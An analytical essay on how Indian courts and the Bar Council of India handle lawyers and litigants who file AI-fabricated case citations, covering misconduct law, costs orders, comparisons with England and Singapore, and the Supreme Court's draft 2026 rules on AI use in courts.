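The Supreme Court cannot skip these steps. In Supreme Court Bar Association v. Union of India (1998), as Supreme Court Observer's *Judging Lawyers* recounts, the Court held that even it could not suspend an advocate's licence, because Parliament had given disciplinary authority to the bar councils. The justices could declare in paragraph 7 of the 2026 ruling what counts as misconduct, but a disciplinary committee must still find that a particular advocate committed it. The Court makes the final decision only if someone appeals.

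Section 49 allows the BCI to make rules on professional conduct, which take effect once the Chief Justice of India approves them. The existing rules forbid advocates from influencing a court by "illegal or improper means" but do not mention checking citations. In ThePrint's *Restriction vs regulation* (2026), Supreme Court lawyer Soutik Banerjee proposed adding verification to the advocate's listed duties to the court. That would be an easy way to provide the guiding principle the justices asked for.

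The BCI has less freedom over penalties, because the Act lists them and the BCI cannot add another, such as a fine, by rule. It can only advise committees which existing penalty suits which breach. A reprimand would be enough for a first offence that the advocate admits at once, and suspension would suit an advocate who conceals the error or repeats it.

### Negligence and misconduct

The Advocates Act punishes "professional or other misconduct" without defining it. The usual starting point is In re P, an Advocate (1963), where the Supreme Court said that negligence alone is not misconduct, but that gross negligence can be if it involves moral turpitude or delinquency. It read those words broadly to include unethical conduct. In Pandurang Dattatraya Khandekar v. Bar Council of Maharashtra (1984), the Court distinguished improper legal advice from advice that is merely wrong, and repeated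 that negligence without moral delinquency is not misconduct.

V.P. Kumaravelu v. Bar Council of India (1997) shows how lenient this test can be. Kumaravelu was a government lawyer in Madras whose office failed to defend a suit, and the court decided it against the government in his absence. The BCI reprimanded him, but the Supreme Court cancelled the reprimand because it found negligence but no moral turpitude or delinquency.

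An advocate who honestly believed a chatbot's output could cite these three decisions in defence. Such a person has been careless, perhaps badly so, but has not tried to deceive anyone. The justices did not cite any of the decisions in July, and paragraph 7 does not require bad faith or gross negligence.

One argument against the advocate is that a false citation misleads a judge, whereas Kumaravelu had let down a client. The Supreme Court has been stricter about misleading judges. In D.P. Chadha v. Triyugi Narain Mishra (2001), it upheld a finding of misconduct against an advocate over a compromise his client had not made. It said that misconduct does not necessarily involve moral turpitude, and that counsel must tell the judge the correct law even when it favours the other side.

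The closest earlier case about a bad citation is State of Orissa v. Nalinikanta Muduli (2004), in which counsel had relied in the High Court on a decision that the Supreme Court had already overruled. The Court called this a matter of serious concern and complained of falling standards at the bar, but it did not order any discipline. Citing an invented case is worse, because an overruled decision was once law. But Muduli does not settle whether it is misconduct, since the Court only rebuked counsel.

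A better comparison is M. Veerabhadra Rao v. Tek Chand (1984), in which the Supreme Court suspended an advocate for attesting an affidavit as if the supposed signatory had signed it in front of him. An advocate who cites and quotes a judgment gives the judge a similar assurance. Rao knew that nobody had signed in his presence, and an advocate who trusts a chatbot knows that nobody has opened the judgment, though not that the case is false. Giving the assurance anyway is close to the delinquency that the older cases require.

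Citing a case from a chatbot without checking it is harder to excuse than citing one from a textbook, headnote or junior's notes without reading the judgment. The defence can reasonably point out that advocates have always relied on such sources and nobody has treated the habit as misconduct. But the person who wrote the textbook had normally read the case, whereas a chatbot can cite a case that does not exist. Few Indian advocates can plausibly claim not to know this after the publicity of 2026. Looking up citations in a standard database also takes less than ten minutes, the advocate Manu Abhishek Bhardwaj told ThePrint.

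Under the older test, an advocate who files several invented rulings and quotations without anyone having looked them up is probably grossly negligent and guilty of misconduct. A single false citation among many that the advocate did check is harder to classify. It seems to be ordinary negligence under the older decisions but misconduct under paragraph 7. A two-judge bench cannot overrule earlier decisions by benches of the same size, so a disciplinary committee has to follow both lines as best it can. The sensible way to reconcile them is to presume gross negligence when an advocate cites a fabricated case without checking it, and to let the advocate rebut that presumption, for example by showing that a careful check missed one item.

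Some senior lawyers want stricter discipline. In ThePrint's article, Gopal Sankaranarayanan argued for "absolute liability" and for temporarily barring offenders from practice, and Tanveer Ahmed Mir argued for a ban of at least three years. A committee can already suspend an advocate for three years under section 35. Making three years the minimum would be too harsh on an advocate who makes one mistake and corrects it before the hearing, and it would discourage advocates from admitting mistakes.

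A judgment five days after *Pooja Ramesh Singh* strengthens the case for treating serious carelessness as misconduct. A bank had removed an advocate, Ajay Vijh, from its panel over an allegedly negligent legal opinion, and his name went on a "caution list" that the Indian Banks' Association circulates. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Autonomy and Self-regulation for Lawyers* (2026), Narasimha and Aradhe held that the list is only for fraud and that professional negligence falls within the exclusive disciplinary jurisdiction of the bar councils. The councils could not punish negligence if it could never amount to misconduct. Banks may still drop lawyers from their own panels, according to Bar and Bench's *Banks cannot blacklist advocates by putting them on caution list*.

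### The reply to Parliament

Four weeks before the July judgment, the BCI said in reply to a parliamentary query about AI in the legal profession that existing law was enough. Bar and Bench's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* reported the reply on 4 June 2026. The BCI said advocates may use AI for preliminary research, drafting, summaries, transcription and managing documents, but must independently verify every statute, precedent, quotation and legal proposition from authoritative sources before relying on it in court.

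The BCI rejected the excuse that a program made the mistake: "The machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court." It also warned advocates not to upload privileged communications or case strategy to insecure platforms. It said that advocates who file false citations or "negligent pleadings" may face proceedings under sections 35 and 36, and that it had the power to issue guidance and professional standards whenever required.

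This was a good statement of an advocate's duty, and its verification requirement went further than paragraph 7 because it covered quotations and propositions as well as cases. The BCI was also right that it needed no new statute. Existing law let it suspend an advocate for citing an invented ruling and also lets it write a rule.

The reply is weaker on whether the present rules are sufficient. A disciplinary committee applies the Act, the BCI's rules and the case law, not an answer to Parliament. Under the case law, ordinary negligence is not misconduct, and the reply's reference to "negligent pleadings" does not address that problem. An express rule would largely solve it, because a committee could decide whether the advocate did the required check instead of arguing about moral delinquency.

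A rule could also settle questions that the reply leaves open. It could define verification as opening the judgment in a law report or official database and finding the quoted passage there. Searching only for the case name would not have exposed the false passage attributed to Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty. The rule could also say who has to check the citations when a junior does the research, a senior advocate argues and a third lawyer signs the papers.

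The justices were right to ask for more than the BCI had offered in June. The rule should be broad, because rules about a particular technology date quickly and a special rule for AI might make other false citations look less serious. These objections are fair, but they do not justify having no rule.

Some legal marketing sites describe "BCI AI guidelines" from before July 2026, but no such document appears to be on public record. Such guidelines would also be hard to reconcile with the reply to Parliament, since the BCI relied on the general law and spoke of issuing guidance when the need arose.

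### What the Bar Council has done since July

By early December 2026, five months after the judgment, there was no public record of the committee the justices had ordered, a guiding principle on fabricated citations, or accompanying disciplinary measures. The BCI may have formed a committee without announcing it. But advocates cannot follow unpublished norms, so on the public record the BCI has not carried out the direction. Because the direction set no deadline, it would be difficult to show that the BCI has disobeyed it.

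Two other BCI projects from the same month could be mistaken for compliance with the Court's direction. One began with the Ajay Vijh case, in which the Court ordered a performance audit of the disciplinary system run by the BCI and the State Bar Councils. The next day, the BCI proposed to meet the following week to set up expert committees, according to LiveLaw's *Following Supreme Court Verdict, BCI To Audit State Bar Councils' Disciplinary Mechanisms* (2026).

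The audit will examine how many complaints the councils receive and decide, how long cases take, how practice varies between regions, and whether the councils have enough staff. A separate team will plan a national academy to train advocates. SCC Online's *BCI to Constitute Committees, Establish National Legal Academy Following SC Directions* (2026) summarises the BCI's announcement in fifteen points, none of which concerns fabricated citations.

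Whether any future norm works could still depend on the audit. LiveLaw's *Black Sheep In Legal Profession Must Be Dealt With Immediately* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had already questioned how effective and timely the BCI's discipline was during a hearing in April. If state committees are slow, an advocate who cites an invented case might continue to practise for years before any penalty.

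The other project is a circular on social media, dated 17 July 2026. It is mainly about advocates and law students who make promotional videos, clip recordings of hearings or advertise for clients online. SCC Online's *Promotional Reels, Client Testimonials, Legal Influencers* reports that the circular classes fake judgments and fabricated citations as legal misinformation, along with manipulated court records and false claims to have appeared in a case. It also bans deepfakes of judges, lawyers and court proceedings.

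The circular's timing and subject count against treating it as partial compliance. The Bar Council of India (BCI) created the sub-committee behind it on 8 June, more than three weeks before the July judgment. The circular applies existing duties to digital platforms and, by its own terms, creates no new ethical code, whereas paragraph 9 calls for a principle about what advocates submit to courts. The best argument for partial compliance is the covering letter, in which the BCI (2026) told State Bar Councils to make advocates aware of the standards on misuse of AI.

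The Bar Council of India's later letter, *Forwarding and publication of the order dated 24.07.2026* (2026), confirms the difference. In it, the council's principal secretary connected the circular with a different Supreme Court order, which restricts the sharing of courtroom recordings. The letter gave State Bar Councils three working days to confirm that they had circulated both documents to every advocate.

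Two parts of the circular would be useful in a norm on citations, and the BCI could adapt them without much work. The circular proposes sorting digital misconduct into minor, serious and aggravated breaches, with a proportionate response to each, and it requires every State Bar Council to set up a channel for complaints.

Meanwhile, advocates get their guidance from judges' warnings. On 21 November, Justice Prasanna B. Varale of the Supreme Court told more than 3,000 advocates never to rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings (Joshi, *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*). He was speaking in Mumbai at a training event that the Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa helped organise. Such events probably help, particularly with junior lawyers, but a speech does not give a disciplinary committee a rule to apply.

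The Supreme Court passed up one opportunity to test the system in Deepak Raheja v. Omkara, the October case in which the appellants' compilation allegedly contained non-existent judgments. The advocate-on-record, who is responsible for filing the papers in the Supreme Court, tried to blame the clients. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the justices criticised this as an attempt to shift responsibility while feigning ignorance.

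That excuse is no better than blaming AI, because an advocate who files a compilation has to know what is in it. But the justices did not identify the false cases or find that AI had produced them, so a disciplinary committee would first have to establish which judgments did not exist. The justices considered imposing costs on the appellants, not the lawyer, and dropped the idea after learning that Raheja had died. Thyagarajan's report mentions no referral to a bar council.

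## Costs and other penalties that courts impose on those who file fabricated cases

A court can penalise someone who files a fabricated case without action by a bar council. It can order costs, criticise the person in its judgment, send the papers to a disciplinary body, or start contempt proceedings. In the Indian cases that made the news in 2026, judges mostly chose to criticise the person.

### What a court can do on its own

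Costs are the simplest penalty because a judge normally has to decide who pays for a case anyway. In ordinary civil suits, Section 35A of the Code of Civil Procedure caps compensation for a false or vexatious claim at Rs 3,000. In Ashok Kumar Mittal v. Ram Kumar Gupta (2009), the Supreme Court doubted that a High Court could use its inherent powers to exceed that cap. The cap does not apply to commercial disputes, and High Courts do not treat it as a limit in writ petitions.

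Criticism in a judgment can hurt an advocate more than a modest costs order, because clients and other judges can read it for years. In State of Uttar Pradesh v. Mohammad Naim (1964), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the person criticised has had a chance to explain, whether the evidence supports the criticism, and whether the case requires it. A judge who discovers a fabricated case while writing the judgment, months after the last hearing, can easily forget to give the advocate that chance.

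A judge can also refer an advocate to the State Bar Council, which decides whether to open a case under the Advocates Act. This option does not apply to litigants who argue in person.

Contempt is the heaviest penalty. Under the Contempt of Courts Act 1971, a court can impose up to six months in prison and a fine of up to Rs 2,000 for conduct that interferes with the course of justice. The interference must be substantial, and the court can let off someone who makes a genuine apology. A contempt finding is therefore plausible against an advocate who lies to a judge about where a false case came from, but not against one who was careless and admits it.

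Courts can also stop an advocate from appearing before them. The Supreme Court upheld that power in R.K. Anand v. Registrar, Delhi High Court (2009), which arose from a television sting about a lawyer's dealings with a prosecution witness. Such a ban is narrower than a suspension by a bar council, since the advocate can still practise elsewhere.

### The flat in Oshiwara

The clearest Indian example of a costs order over a fabricated case comes from an eviction dispute. In January 2007, Deepak Shivkumar Bahry licensed his flat in the Mumbai suburb of Oshiwara to a film company, Heart & Soul Entertainment. The licence ran for 22 months and allowed only residential use. Bahry ended it in May 2008, alleging a breach, but the company stayed.

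The company argued that Bahry had directed a film for it and that his bad reputation had kept the film from release, according to SCC Online's *Bombay HC imposes Rs 50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-Generated Submissions*. It said the production contract gave it a lien over the flat, a right to keep the property until he compensated it for the loss. It also sued him separately, claiming he had agreed to transfer the flat.

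The authority that hears such cases under Maharashtra's rent law ordered the company to leave the flat in April 2009. The Additional Commissioner for the Konkan Division reversed that order, and Bahry petitioned the Bombay High Court the same year. Justice M.M. Sathaye restored the eviction order on 7 January 2026. He held that the commissioner had ignored the clauses limiting the flat to residential use and should not have considered the film contract.

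Mohammed Yasin, a director of the company, argued its case himself. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions*, reports that he filed written submissions in February and April 2025. The submissions relied on a case called Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates ("w/o" means "wife of"), but Yasin gave no citation and supplied no copy. Sathaye and his law clerks searched for the case and could not find it.

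Sathaye also noticed bullet points, a lot of repetition and green boxes with tick marks. He concluded that Yasin had used ChatGPT or a similar tool and signed the result without checking it.

The formatting is weak evidence, although chatbots often used ticks in green boxes at the time. The missing case is better evidence but not conclusive, because a name without a reference could belong to an unreported order of a lower court. However, Yasin was responsible for producing the judgment, and a litigant who cannot produce a judgment should not rely on it.

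Sathaye ordered the respondent to pay Rs 50,000 within two weeks to the High Court Employees Medical Fund. In setting the amount, he considered repeated adjournments as well as the false citation, according to Bar and Bench. He said that similar filings would lead to costs in future, and that an advocate who made one might face referral to the Bar Council. Verdictum's *Using AI Tool Is Welcome, But Advocates & Parties Must Cross Verify* gives the judgment's neutral citation as 2026:BHC-AS:828.

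The respondent was technically the company, although most reports say that Yasin had to pay. He appeared as a director, but SCC Online mistakenly lists him among the advocates.

The company then asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. Bahry's senior counsel was Madhavi Divan, who later exposed the false citations in Pooja Ramesh Singh's appeal. The Court issued a short order on 20 March in *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. v. Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026). Yasin told Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi that he wanted to challenge only the High Court's remarks in paragraph 22 about the non-existent judgment, which he said he had never cited.

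The justices did not decide whether that was true. They removed the remarks, as Yasin wanted, but did so "as a matter of indulgence" and added that the "menace is rampant in all Courts". They also did not apply the questions from Mohammad Naim, so the order doesn't clarify when such criticism is unfair.

The justices did not mention the Rs 50,000 in costs. Yasin challenged only the remarks, so the eviction and the order to pay both appear to stand. But the Court struck out the criticism that largely explained the costs order, leaving the adjournments as the remaining reason for it. There appears to be no public record of whether the company paid.

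### One order counted more than once

On 3 July 2026, the day after the ruling in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Free Press Journal published a High Court advocate's column about lawyers who submit fictitious cases. The column described Bahry's case by name and then "another recent case" in which the Bombay High Court had imposed costs of Rs 50,000 on a litigant for a "non-existing" judgment.

These are almost certainly the same order, since the court, the sum and the complaint about "dumping" material all match. *Bombay HC Fines Litigant ₹50,000 For Citing Fake AI-Generated Judgment* (Mahajani, 2026) reported the order in the same newspaper in January and named Yasin, the company and the flat. There appears to be no separate July 2026 order penalising advocates in the Bombay High Court.

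The columnist may even have used the dispute three times, because another of the column's examples is a Supreme Court bench that called AI-generated case law a "menace", the word Bindal and Bishnoi used when they removed the remarks against Yasin's company. The only other example is the Vijayawada property case, in which the trial judge had found the false rulings with an AI tool. So the column, which is about lawyers who file fabricated cases, probably contains no example of a lawyer doing so. It also doesn't mention that the remarks were removed. Anyone who cites it as evidence that Indian courts fine advocates for false citations is relying on a mistake.

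### Two later cases without costs

Lawyers filed the disputed material in Deepak Raheja v. Omkara. News reports from December 2025 and October 2026 cover different stages of this one case, though readers could easily mistake them for reports of two incidents.

Omkara Assets Reconstruction had taken over loans to two companies that own luxury hotels in Bengaluru and Pune. It demanded about Rs 787 crore from them in February 2023 and later took them to the NCLT. Raheja, a promoter of the Bengaluru company, appealed to the Supreme Court. In early December 2025, Omkara's senior counsel, Neeraj Kishan Kaul, told the justices that Raheja's written rejoinder cited more than 100 judgments that did not exist. LatestLaws reports that some were allegedly criminal rulings presented as insolvency precedents, and that the same ruling was cited for different propositions. Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine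 George Masih said they would "take the appellant to task" if the allegation proved true.

Legal Service India's *Indiscriminate Use of AI in Legal Submissions* reports that on 10 December Raheja's senior counsel, C.A. Sundaram, admitted that AI had helped to prepare the rejoinder, apologised, and asked to withdraw it. Omkara wanted the justices to refuse to hear the appeal on its merits because of the false citations. They heard it anyway and dismissed it in October 2026.

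The Court was right to hear the appeal. Whether the hotel companies had defaulted on their loans had nothing to do with Raheja's legal research, and insolvency affects employees and other creditors who had no part in it. But a court that declines to throw out the case needs some other penalty. The justices dropped the idea of costs when they learned that Raheja had died, and they imposed no other penalty.

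Ten months after the reported admission, nobody had to pay anything. Raheja's death was a humane reason to spare his estate, but not the advocate-on-record who had blamed the clients. Thyagarajan reports that the senior counsel, by contrast, took responsibility and asked for forgiveness on the appellants' behalf.

The Madhya Pradesh High Court was harsher in tone in November 2026, but it does not seem to have ordered costs either. Piyush Mani Tiwari, an acting sub-inspector at police headquarters in Bhopal, had challenged his dismissal. The state government argued that a High Court may not reweigh the evidence in such a case, citing "State of Andhra Pradesh vs. S.S. Mohammad Nisar", (2008) 5 SCC 230. According to Bar and Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law*, Justice Vivek Kumar Singh found no such judgment. That citation belongs to Sidhartha Vashisht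 v. State (NCT of Delhi), which concerns the suspension of a sentence during a criminal appeal.

The government could have cited a real case to make its point. In State of Andhra Pradesh v. S. Sree Rama Rao (1963), the Supreme Court held that a High Court does not sit as a court of appeal over a disciplinary inquiry. The invented name partly resembles that one, as one would expect from a language model trained on many citations of the real case without learning its details.

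Singh called the reply "callous and irresponsible" and said that such citations come close to misleading the court. He sent his judgment to the state's Law Secretary and the Advocate General, whose office is supposed to check what its lawyers file. That was a sensible response to a government litigant, because taxpayers would have paid any costs, whereas the Advocate General can change how the office works. It would have been better still to ask for a written account of who drafted the reply and what had changed since.

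In these three cases, only a company without a lawyer had to pay. Sathaye had warned that advocates would face stricter treatment than litigants. That is right in principle, because an advocate has the training and usually the databases to check a citation, but so far courts seem to be doing something closer to the opposite.

### Who pays in England and Singapore

Courts in England and Singapore usually make the lawyer pay. Both follow the test in Ridehalgh v. Horsefield, a 1994 English appeal. The judge decides whether the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and whether this caused the other side unnecessary costs. If so, the judge decides whether it is just to make the lawyer cover some or all of them.

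The leading English case is Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, sued his local council over its refusal to house him, and his barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, Ayinde's side dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. In spring 2025 Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. He also cut £7,000 from the costs the council owed Ayinde's side.

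On 6 June 2025 two senior judges considered whether the barrister should also face contempt proceedings. They held that the evidence met the threshold but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and had already been publicly criticised. They referred her to the barristers' regulator.

The same judgment dealt with an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research done by his client, the claimant. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. The advocate-on-record in Raheja should have received the same response.

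Cork v. Smith, the Pinsent Masons case that the Supreme Court of India cited in July, began when the firm made a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's appointments to someone else. The judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. On 30 March 2026, the firm replied with the invented quotation, which it attributed to the insolvency rules.

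SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* explains that a junior associate took the words from an AI tool, which had warned that the text was unverified, and told the supervisors about neither the tool nor the warning. When asked to account for the quotation, the firm wrote on 14 April that it was only a summary. Judge Mullen held that this answer misled the court a second time. He thought carelessness more likely than dishonesty, and left the Solicitors Regulation Authority to decide whether anyone had broken the professional rules. He indicated that a clear explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, with the firm bearing the related costs.

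*Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025), a High Court dispute over a loan, was Singapore's first reported case of a lawyer citing a fabricated authority. The claimants' lawyer cited an invented case for the proposition that an occasional loan between acquaintances is not moneylending. The opposing lawyer could not find the case and told him so. The claimants' lawyer then filed amended submissions and blamed typographical errors, and admitted only under questioning that the case did not exist. Nine days later he said that a junior had probably used an AI app and that the case had been a "placeholder".

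Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing ordered the lawyer to pay the other side S$800 personally. The sum was small because the legal point was uncontroversial, and the opponent had in any case dropped the defence that point answered. Tan counted the lawyer's lack of candour heavily against him, but said that a court should deal with grave misconduct through disciplinary action rather than higher costs.

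Justice S Mohan was stricter about financial penalties in the Singapore High Court's *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (2026). The defendants' lawyer, Goh Peck San, had cited two invented cases in his closing submissions after a six-day trial. Another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, had supplied the draft. Sidhu blamed a paralegal who had since left the firm, and neither lawyer could say whether anyone had used AI.

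The two men accepted that they should pay, proposed a total of S$1,500, and asked to settle the matter privately. Mohan refused and ordered each to pay S$5,000. The invented cases concerned who had to prove that the lender was exempt from the moneylending law, a central issue on which he had specifically asked for argument. He rejected Sidhu's offer to cover Goh's share and forbade both men to pass any of the costs on to their clients. He added that lawyers in a future case might face disciplinary action too.

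The two Singapore decisions are not fully consistent. Tan described personal costs as mainly compensation, while Mohan said they serve to compensate and to punish, and he clearly set the amount to deter. Yet his order gave the winning side nothing extra, because he fixed the costs of the whole litigation at S$180,000 and counted the lawyers' S$10,000 towards that total, so the losing clients owed S$170,000. The order therefore punished the lawyers and benefited their clients, which is reasonable if the clients had nothing to do with the citations.

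The English test compensates the other side, so if that side spent no time on the false case, there is no basis for a personal costs order, as Tan accepted. In Bahry's case in Bombay, the judge and his clerks did the searching. Under Ridehalgh, the citation might therefore have led to no payment at all, whereas Sathaye could order the company to pay for wasting the court's time and send the money to a fund for court staff. Indian judges would do well to keep that freedom and also adopt the English practice of identifying which lawyer failed to check and making that lawyer pay.

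### Whether the penalties deter

The public tracker that Demir cited lists more than 2,000 court matters. This count cannot show whether penalties work, because it rises when more lawyers use AI, when opponents start looking for false citations, and when judges write about them instead of ignoring them. A better test would compare the share of false citations in random samples of filings from before and after a well-known penalty. Nobody appears to have published such a study for India.

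The dates of individual cases are more informative. Goh filed his closing submissions on 7 July 2025, more than three weeks before Tan made the S$800 order, so his case does not show that a small penalty failed to deter. However, the Singapore courts had warned lawyers since 2024, in their guide on generative AI, to verify every case. Raheja's rejoinder similarly came before both the Bombay order and the July ruling.

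The Pinsent Masons case is better evidence because the firm sent its first letter to the court almost ten months after the Ayinde judgment, which had been widely reported among English lawyers, and had every resource it needed to check a quotation. In the American case ByoPlanet v. Johansson, a lawyer continued to misuse AI after explicit notice that the citations were false, and the court eventually imposed a penalty of nearly $86,000, according to Legal Service India. That penalty may have deterred other lawyers.

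Even modest costs should deter an advocate who knows the risk from filing without checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unchecked submission has a 20% chance of containing a fabricated case, that someone notices the fabrication half the time, and that the court then always imposes a penalty of Rs 50,000. The expected cost of not checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50,000, or Rs 5,000, to avoid perhaps ten minutes' work. If judges penalise only one in ten of the fabrications they notice, the expected cost falls to Rs 500. Indian courts would therefore probably gain more from ordering costs regularly than from ordering larger sums occasionally.

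Penalties are less likely to deter people who do not think they are taking a risk. Goh told the court he had not known that lawyers could use ChatGPT for research. Sidhu said he had forbidden his staff to use AI tools, and then read the draft about twice without looking up the cases. People who represent themselves are even harder to deter, because they seldom follow legal news and have no professional reputation to protect. Two of the other Singapore cases that Mohan mentioned involved such litigants.

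A filing rule can catch some of these mistakes before a judge sees them. Singapore requires each side to file copies of all its authorities. In both Singapore cases, the invented authorities were missing from the bundle, which should have alerted the lawyers. Yasin supplied neither a copy nor a reference, and a court office could have returned his submissions for that reason alone.

Requiring lawyers to file copies of the cases they cite would not catch every fabrication. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that first made the problem famous, the judge demanded copies of the missing decisions and the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. A court office would therefore need to require copies from an official database or a recognised law report.

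## Rules for the use of AI inside Indian courts

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India opened their July judgment by announcing their resolve to adopt AI as an aid to adjudication, with a human in the loop at every stage. They declared zero tolerance for fabricated precedents but did not tell lawyers or judges to stop using AI, adding in paragraph 7 that the ruling had no bearing on "the rightful use of AI".

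Besides false citations, they worried that AI can take the place of a judge's own thinking, unlike the earlier technologies that courts had absorbed without trouble. They feared that people who get used to delegating their reasoning will lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which takes long practice to acquire. On this view, a judge who let a chatbot decide a case would be at fault even if every citation were genuine.

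In paragraph 5, the judges described control of the technology as staying two steps ahead of it and choosing deliberately when and where to use it. They accepted that court judgments cannot settle those choices, and left them to regulations then under discussion. The July judgment therefore covers what happens if a fabricated case gets into an order, but not whether a trial judge may ask a chatbot to summarise a pleading.

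### The example of Garfield Law

The justices cited Garfield Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts, as their one example of AI doing legal work well. The Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales approved the firm in 2025. It has since won a county court claim over an unpaid fee, a result the justices thought could be "gratifying, even inspiring".

A footnote in the judgment quotes the regulator's reasons for approving the firm. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. The system takes each step only after the client approves it, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The firm must also carry insurance and supervise claims more closely during the launch phase.

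Garfield avoids fabricated precedents by never letting the system suggest any. This suits debt claims, which usually depend on a contract and an invoice. It would not suit a tribunal deciding whether a guarantee survives a demerger, because that decision requires precedents. The example supports giving AI narrow tasks under a named person's responsibility, but it does not show how to check case law.

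### The committee and its draft

Narasimha chairs the Supreme Court's AI committee, according to LiveLaw and Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The other members are Justices K.V. Viswanathan and Joymalya Bagchi. On 3 June 2026, the committee published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* and invited comments by 20 June, a deadline it later moved to 15 July.

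Narasimha therefore signed the July judgment while his own committee's draft rules were under consultation. This was not improper, and it should make it easier to bring the draft into line with the judgment.

The rules do not appear to be in force. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called them a draft on 24 November, and there appears to be no public record that they had been notified by early December.

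Even a final version would not take effect everywhere at once. The Chief Justice of India would choose the date for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would choose it for that court and the courts and tribunals within its jurisdiction. This is awkward for a national body like the NCLT. The Supreme Court's committee would supervise the NCLT's use of AI, but each bench's starting date seems to depend on the local High Court, so the Mumbai bench could come under the rules months before or after the Delhi benches.

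### What courts could use AI for

Under the draft, a court would need written approval before using an AI system. Approval would come from a new Apex Body at the Supreme Court or an AI committee of judges at each High Court. The approving body would first receive an assessment of the system's training data, security and risk of hallucination, and could order a trial in an isolated environment, with no effect on real cases. Each court would keep a register of approved systems and audit them at least once a year.

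Regulation 19 lists the permitted uses. They include:

- scheduling hearings and finding defects in new filings
- transcribing hearings and translating judgments
- legal research, retrieving precedents, checking citations and summarising documents
- chatbots that explain court procedure to litigants

Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* also lists drafting assistance as a permitted use. This covers only standard forms, notices, summonses and administrative documents, so a court that wanted to use AI to draft judgments would need separate written approval.

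Regulation 20 bans other uses. Nobody may reach a judicial outcome by algorithm alone, or use AI to score people for flight risk or credibility or to predict how a party or witness will behave. The draft calls these bans absolute, but a few have exceptions. For example, a court may train a system on personal data with approval.

One rule forbids undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI in any process that may materially affect a party's rights. It would probably have covered the NCLT's 2024 order, if a chatbot did supply the order's precedents. Read strictly, the rule would also cover nearly every language model, including the research tools that regulation 19 permits. The committee's definition of explainability could exempt these models, because a system qualifies if it can give an understandable account of how it reached its output. A chatbot can always produce such an account, but the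 account may not be true.

The draft also contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI, and a court that restricts a tool would have to give written reasons. The committee titled the next regulation "Innovation over Restraint". This is hard to reconcile with the July judgment, in which the committee's chairman called for extra caution.

### Verification and the written waiver

Regulation 8 would make the officer who uses AI solely accountable for the resulting decision. A judge could not excuse a clearly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or the system's opacity. AI output would be advisory only, and its user would have to take reasonable care to verify it before relying on it.

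The same regulation lets the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing. This waiver is a bad idea for precedents. A judge could note that time was short, cite a fabricated case without checking it, and comply fully with the regulation. Under paragraph 7 of the July judgment, a higher court would still have to cancel the order. The committee should exclude precedents, statutes and quotations from the waiver. That would leave little of the waiver, since a separate exception already covers reliable administrative tools.

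The duty to verify also applies only to AI output, but a judge often cannot tell whether a citation came from a chatbot. It would be simpler to require judges to check every authority they rely on.

### Disclosure and sanctions

The draft would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists in work that may affect how their case proceeds. Lawyers and litigants would file a declaration with any document they had used AI to prepare. The draft refers to standard forms for both disclosures but does not include them. A judge could also ask which system someone used, how much it contributed, and what they did to verify the result.

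The definition of generative AI contains a stricter requirement, that nobody may file AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through a "designated centralised mechanism". Regulation 44 would create an AI Content Verification Authority to manage the standards and tools. It is unclear whether an advocate who used a chatbot to shorten two paragraphs would have to wait for this authority to clear the petition. If so, the delays could be serious, and the committee should drop the requirement or limit it to citations.

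The draft would make anyone who submits fabricated AI material fully responsible for it and let the court make any order it thinks fit. The Alternative Law Forum, a legal group in Bengaluru, objects that the draft leaves the consequences undefined and gives courts too much discretion. The objection is fair, because courts have so far treated people who filed fabricated cases unevenly.

If a court breaches one of the bans, the AI committee can order remedies such as suspending the system, and a party harmed by the breach can apply to the court for relief. The draft sets no penalty for a judge who fails to verify a citation, so any discipline would have to come through the existing procedures for judges and tribunal members.

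### Objections from lawyers

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, sent the committee a clause-by-clause report in July. SCAORA's executive committee presented it to Narasimha and Aradhe, the two judges who had just decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh*.

SCAORA's most useful proposal to the committee, as reported by Bar and Bench, is to replace the declaration of AI use with a certificate that the advocate has personally verified every citation, precedent and statute relied on. The association argues that advocates already answer for every filing and that a declaration might prejudice the judge against their clients.

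A certificate of verification is better than a declaration about AI, because a judge who reads that a lawyer used ChatGPT still doesn't know whether the cases exist. The certificate addresses that question, whatever the source of the error. SCAORA would attach it to special leave petitions, which ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. That is too narrow, because Singh's case reached the Court as a statutory appeal, and most false citations enter a case in courts and tribunals well below it.

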